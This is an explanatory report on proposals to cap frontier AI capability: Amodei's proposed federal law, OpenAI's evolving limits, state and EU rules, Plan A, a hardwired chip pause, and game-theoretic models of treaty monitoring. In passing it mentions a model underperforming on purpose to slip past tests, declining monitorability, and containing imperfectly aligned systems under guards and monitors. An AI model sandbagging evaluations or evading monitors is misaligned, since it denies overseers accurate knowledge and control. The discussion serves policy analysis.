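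On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures could help verify a cap, but none of them sets one. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump's signature would not protect a stronger agreement from antitrust suits, since the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case against oil companies that tacit approval by officials gave no immunity.

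### Amodei's five principles for a law

By the end of November, Amodei wanted mandatory rules for all frontier companies. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a five-part federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The first is risk assessment. A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it starts training the model, when it starts using the model internally, and when it releases the model. It would disclose serious incidents publicly. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the company could share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators instead of publishing it.

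The second is mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, after following a defined administrative process. Testers would also try to break the defences around model weights and research secrets. The third would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators.

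Fourth, Amodei wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He would allow companies to use AI to help develop new models, but not to let AI build its successor without human involvement. He would bar a model much more capable than its predecessors from helping to improve the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that Google DeepMind had only a day earlier attributed Gemini's gains to self-improvement.

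The wait matters more as research speeds up. If each AI system helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the systems work. But the wait applies only to "much more capable" systems, so a developer could make many small improvements without triggering it, and a regulator would have to add them up.

The fifth element is the closest to a collective cap. Regulators could block the training or deployment of any model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency, such as the US government's AI testing centre, would choose the thresholds. This resembles Anthropic's abandoned company policy, except that it would bind all the frontier companies, and somebody other than the developer would judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

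### Capping capability or capping compute

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. This makes sense if the aim is to target danger directly. Better algorithms let a developer build a stronger model with the same chips, and a compute limit would also hold back safe work. But chips are much easier to count than capabilities are to measure, because a test can miss a dangerous ability and a model might underperform on purpose.

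Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a compute rule that avoids part of the usual objection. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would apply only to the share used for improving capabilities. In their example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

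How companies use their compute also matters. In Gan's simulations, a pause did far more good when the leader continued its safety research than when it gave all its compute to customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, research that doesn't add capabilities rises only from 4 to 11 per cent of compute. Most of the rest goes to customers, which keeps companies profitable and may make the rule easier to accept. But Gan's results suggest that giving more compute to safety research would do more good.

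The two approaches can also support each other. Under this proposal, companies would record which model ran each job, who started it and which chips it used. In a longer version, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest using the same records to check that a company waits before letting a new model contribute to research. That would supply the log that Tech Trenches found missing from Anthropic's 14-day experiment. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

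### OpenAI's evolving limits

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles for shared industry standards. The first would put "evolving limits" on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, because OpenAI thinks people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

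The first principle goes further than anything in Amodei's plan, which would let capability rise as long as safety keeps up. Altman wrote that the limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grow, and that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be. He called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

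One of those details is how to measure intelligence. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. If it gives four correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is about 2.8.

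Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure because it is a single number that anyone with access to a model can calculate, and it doesn't top out at 100 per cent like an exam score. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability. OpenAI decided to publish its own progress on perplexity despite the commercial sensitivity.

Perplexity is less suitable as a legal or contractual limit. It depends on the text used to measure it, so developers would need to share a test set that none of them had trained on. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to succeed at tasks rather than to predict text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its finished model became far more capable. There is also no obvious way to convert perplexity into intelligence relative to people, since a model can predict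 text better than any person and still fail at things people do easily.

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing), because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Monitorability is a more specific criterion than OpenAI's long-term goal, and tests could probably check it.

The proposal relies on standards agreed between companies, with no enforcer and no particular role for government. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, read the OpenAI essay as amounting to no limits at all. That seems too harsh on the second principle, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards limits a developer if someone else judges the demonstration, though nobody yet does so. An agreement between companies alone to hold back capability is also the arrangement most exposed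 to antitrust law.

### What existing laws cap

No American state law in force by early December 2026 capped capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework, but officials can't stop a training run or a release.

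SB 53 could in principle make a company's voluntary cap binding, because a developer that wrote a cap into its framework and broke it would face a penalty. The law also gives companies a reason to leave caps out of their frameworks. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another for their real decisions.

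New York came closer to a legal cap. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor removed that ban and brought the act close to California's disclosure model. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

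The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The threshold triggers these duties but doesn't limit how large a model can be. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand changes, restrict a model's availability, order its withdrawal, or fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission cannot stop a training run.

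The act's voluntary code of practice applies to earlier stages. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They follow a common procedure but set their own criteria, so the code does not create a common cap.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Earliest stage it can block | Who can block |
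|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Capability thresholds set by an agency | Training | Regulators |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Thresholds in perplexity and other tests | Not specified | Nobody named |
| California's SB 53 | Compute and revenue | None | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Mainly compute | Release | European Commission |

### Objections to a legal cap

Some critics think a law would protect the companies that ask for it. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, says many of the outside auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic's circle. This suspicion predates the essays. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself.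 Critics aren't convinced* noted that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause came days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares.

The proposed law would exempt smaller companies and bind the leaders first, since they reach each threshold before anyone else. A cap would also let followers catch up, which an incumbent would not normally want. But a newcomer would become subject to the law just as it began to threaten the leaders, who by then would have helped to shape the tests. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said that Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes. A draft bill from the company that became public in October would have overridden state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can build on, and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability.

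A simpler remedy for the objection about auditors is for the government to license them and pay them from a levy on the companies. Even independent supervisors may fail to act. The Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, when 31 of their warnings were still unresolved. Evaluators inside AI companies could also see a danger and have no effect unless someone must respond to their reports within a set time.

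A second objection is that a domestic cap helps foreign rivals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable work to steal. This is ChinaTalk's argument about the slipstream, and it is stronger for a legal cap than for one company's cap because a law would slow every American leader at once. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. These measures give the US more time, but a cap that had to last for years would probably need China's agreement.

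Trump's opposition may be the largest practical obstacle. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled because Republicans have followed the president in dismissing calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. He would also influence how any law worked, because Amodei proposes leaving the thresholds to an agency, and an administration that disliked the law could set them so high that no model reached them. Congress could guard against this by writing initial thresholds into the law, though this would make them harder to update.

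Le Pogam's sharpest criticism, as reported by Freedom Bunker, is that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI systems but ignores the same problem in the people who could shut them down. An official who can block a model could use that power to punish a company or favour a friendly one. Amodei's defined administrative process would partly protect against this, especially if companies could appeal to a court, and stricter state laws would still offer some protection if federal officials were too lax. But neither would help much if the government wanted to keep the most capable systems for itself.

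Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts expect it to miss the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that it would constrain companies. He says they could game the risk reports, and that laboratories already run tests that don't force them to do anything.

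### Would Amodei accept a pause that included everyone?

thezvi wants Amodei to answer a question that the writer Scott Alexander had raised, which is whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes that it can be built safely. A pause that included everyone would answer only the first reason.

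thezvi presumes that Amodei would oppose even a universal pause, and thinks he should say so and rest his case on the other two reasons. In January 2026, however, Amodei had joined Hassabis in favouring a pause that every competitor observed. A short universal pause to finish safety work is different from an indefinite one, so the two statements may be consistent. His latest essay doesn't separate them.

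Amodei's answer would affect what others can hope to get from an agreement. If he mainly objects to pausing while others continue, he is in an assurance game, and a verified agreement that included China should change his mind. If he would also refuse a joint halt, verification would not win his consent, and rivals could at most agree with him on a slower pace. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognise this.

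## Caps agreed between rival states

A national law can stop only the developers in its own country, so a cap that covered both the United States and China would take an agreement between their governments. Because they don't trust each other, each would need to check what the other was doing.

By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were discussing AI, but not a capability cap. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed the risks and said the country had to keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead of China (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026).

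### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is Plan A in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used for his catch-up model. Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction, and describes year by year how events could unfold if the United States made good decisions and every other country acted in its own interest. In this scenario, the two powers agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause frontier development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

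AI keeps advancing between the agreement and the pause. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries set a common ceiling on capability and raise it together, at the same rate. They stop at expert level because guards and monitors could probably contain such systems inside locked data centres even if the systems' goals were somewhat wrong. The same methods would fail with a superintelligence. Plan A's cap is therefore a safety threshold that depends on containing AI systems nobody has fully aligned.

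New chips would be relatively easy to control, because a few companies design them and a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their influence. The makers would sell only to licensed buyers, and both governments would send auditors. Finding the chips already sold would be harder. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as power plants produce, and sales records should lead inspectors to most of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. The monitoring equipment for these sites would take another year or two to develop.

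*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also judges that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold. The 98.5 per cent figure is therefore the most doubtful, and it comes from the group whose plan depends on it. Small computers matter less, because the largest training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

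The plan assumes that each side hides whatever it can. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies to critics that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On Gan's assumption about how research speed depends on compute, a thirtieth of the compute would still give more than a sixth of the speed. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on the secret project not obtaining the legal models or the methods behind them.

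Alexander gives three reasons for not pausing much longer: agreements between rivals tend to collapse, the hidden chips eventually become dangerous, and better algorithms will one day let a university-sized computer train a dangerous system. He thinks China could plausibly accept the deal because it shares many American fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would favour it. That also makes the deal harder to sell in Washington. By late July Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, favoured starting with American rules and then inviting China to match them, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The American cap would then be unilateral at first, and on Gan's figures a follower like China would catch up in less than a year if the United States halted completely.

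### Chips that can't train, and a limit on training runs

More than two dozen researchers published a different plan, the "hardwired pause", in October 2026, and two of them explain it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The plan would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and replace them with inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but can't practically train a new one. Some versions would build the approved model's design and weights into the circuits. Chipmakers would phase out the older chips as new ones became available, and the pause would last about ten years.

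In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause in AI development would be feasible because the chip supply chain is narrow. According to the English version in Mint, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A cheat training models well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were serving customers.

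Limiting the chips to approved models matters as much as removing the operations that training needs. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt each task, so chips that could run any model quickly would still perform much of the computation needed to train one.

The hardwired pause is less flexible than Plan A's cap. It holds capability near today's frontier regardless of what safety research finds, although it would allow training chips in internationally governed research centres. The proposal acknowledges that the pause needs a census of existing chips, strict monitoring of factories and rules to keep the owners of approved models from exploiting a monopoly.

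The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and restrict research that could make smaller runs dangerous. The paper acknowledges that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI systems and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and might expose secrets to inspectors. It includes a staged plan because governments are unlikely to sign the whole text at once.

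| Proposal | What it limits | Length | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Capability, under a shared and rising ceiling | Ceiling from the early 2030s, pause from 2035 to 2040 | Audited data centres |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | About ten years | Monitoring of chip factories |
| MIRI draft treaty | Size of training runs, and some research | Potentially decades | Tracking chips and checking how owners use them |

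### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Gan works out how good inspections must be for two countries to keep a joint pause. His payoffs are invented, like those in the earlier models.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which they share equally unless only one advances and takes it all. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while secretly advancing as the other pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries advance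 and get 1.0 each.

Suppose inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m per month, and that a discovery is useful only within a response window of w months. The chance that cheating goes undetected for the whole window is e^(−mw). If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries receive a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting while a rival advances would bring a payoff of only 0.6.

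Cheating is then worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) on average. Pausing is at least as good when

e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2 = 0.68, or mw ≥ 0.383

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.032, or roughly a 3 per cent chance of discovery each month.

The countries will also accept only so much monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so they will accept a rate of at most 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056. Above that rate, they do better to refuse the agreement and race, and below 0.032, they gain by cheating. Between the two rates, each prefers to sign and then comply, but both may still race after signing if each expects the other to.

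At the lower limit on the detection rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret advance, so it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cheating is deterred only because a 32 per cent chance of losing 1.5 cancels out a 68 per cent chance of gaining 0.7. A government that wanted control more than Gan assumes, or doubted that anyone would respond, would cheat and probably get away with it. Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent would take a detection rate of 0.19 per month, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what either would pay.

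The model's cost term also includes only resources. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors inside an AI data centre might learn how to attack it or copy what it holds. If governments included that danger in the cost, the upper limit on monitoring would fall.

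### Why time works against a pause

In Gan's model, installed compute doubles every six months even while both countries pause. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The capability gap between the countries stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and needs less time to catch up with the paused leader. The leader has only that time to respond, so inspectors have to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on.

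| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Cost to each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement fails at month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556) and the payoff falls below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would fund them.

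Cooperation lasts longer if the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk during a joint pause by about a third. In the game, where that risk is 10 per cent, the cut raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting.

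A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. The same happens if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

Gan's main example probably makes an agreement with China look more durable than it would be. An earlier estimate based on China's share of world compute suggested a catch-up time of about nine months, not twelve, and Gan finds that cooperation with such a follower lasts only until month 8. At half the monitoring cost, his figures put the limit a little past month 24. If the leader could expect 60 per cent of the control instead of half, the agreement would fail before month 3, because the follower would gain less from cooperating. Insisting on locking in the US lead would therefore make China more likely to cheat.

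Beliefs about the danger change the result even more. If both governments accepted the risks in Gan's simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. Cooperation then lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If both governments instead put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 28 per cent, cooperation would last only until month 0.1, because they would gain too little from pausing.

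The clock also depends on treating any overtaking as a decisive defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader restarts and still finishes first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat in this example.

Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than any of these limits, but its controls on new chips would constrain a secret project. If every new chip went to an audited site, the project could not grow with the rest of the industry, and only better algorithms would speed it up. The greater danger would come from the declared chips. A government could expel the inspectors and turn all its data centres to capability research at once, and the longer the pause lasted, the more computing power it would have.

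Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a similar point about a deal that breaks down after years of chip production, which could make an intelligence explosion faster. If one expects the ordinary path to end in extinction, a faster explosion adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the pause might create one. The hardwired pause instead lengthens the response window as the years pass, provided the census finds the old chips, because a country that abandoned the pause after those chips were gone would first have to make new ones.

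### What a joint pause does to the danger

In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80 per cent in a race to 27 per cent if both countries comply with a joint 12-month pause, and to 7 per cent if they comply with a 24-month one. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it almost as much, to 29 per cent, but an agreement allows a longer pause.

If the danger from one country remains after the other finishes, the risk rises from 7 to 79 per cent, compared with 99 per cent in a race. The follower learns about safety more slowly than the leader and still has to pass through the most dangerous levels of capability. Gan finds that the risk under a lone 12-month pause falls from 94 to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as quickly as the leader. An agreement that pauses training but leaves each side to do its own safety research would miss much of this benefit.

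A slower takeoff also makes a joint pause less effective. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### Threatening the data centres

Plan A tries to prevent a sudden breakout through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the messages or attack the nearby data centres.

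A looser version of the idea relies on deterrence instead of a treaty. On this view, states will sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through AI, whether by secretly corrupting its training runs or by bombing its data centres, and fear of this already restrains them all. But no state can be sure what would provoke an attack, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, because a country that expects a rival's AI to dominate it has a reason to strike first.

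Gan's game doesn't include sabotage, but his payoffs show why it is attractive. If a country caught cheating lost its data centres and got 0 instead of 1.0, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would fall by about a third, and cooperation would last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. But a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm destroys a compliant country's data centres would reduce the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.25, and each country would pay a sixth less for monitoring.

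Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres could make both sides less safe. Each side would be tempted to seize or destroy the other's data centres before its own were attacked, and might act hastily on a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because some missiles would survive a first strike, so neither side has to fire early. Friedman also objects that the AI 2040 plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although their governments would bargain over the arrangement.

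Withholding messages is a much better threat than bombing. It stops the chips without killing anyone, and the messages can resume if the alarm proves false. But a country planning a breakout would first try to remove the lock from its chips, so inspectors would have to check the chips themselves. Whichever threat the countries chose, they would also need rules for what counts as a breach and who decides. Another critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes Plan A for offering little beyond mutual visibility and mutual destruction. An incident channel like the one announced in September could at least let a government explain a suspicious signal before the other side acted on it.

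### Missiles and the ozone layer

The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia are the closest precedent for inspections. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, the two countries declared their missiles and bombers, exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. Like missiles, chips in large data centres can be counted and are hard to hide. An American government paper from 1989, which Gan cites, distinguished three verification tasks that an AI agreement would also require: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having a response ready in time.

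AI does not share the slow pace of the nuclear case. A country that hid a few extra warheads could not disarm its rival, which had hundreds more on submarines, so inspectors could miss some cheating without putting either side in danger. A hidden AI programme might gain a decisive lead, and its chips, unlike missiles, are also useful for ordinary business. The nuclear treaties also lasted only as long as relations between the states allowed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

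The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better precedent for a cap enforced through supply. Few companies made the chemicals, and the treaty restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, so joining was in almost everyone's interest. An AI agreement could similarly restrict trade in chips with countries that don't join. Plan A would also offer other countries data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they create.

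But manufacturers found substitutes for the banned chemicals, and nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI system. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere, where a training run leaves no trace. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The ozone layer could tolerate a six-year delay in detection, but in Gan's example the response window is never longer than 12 months.
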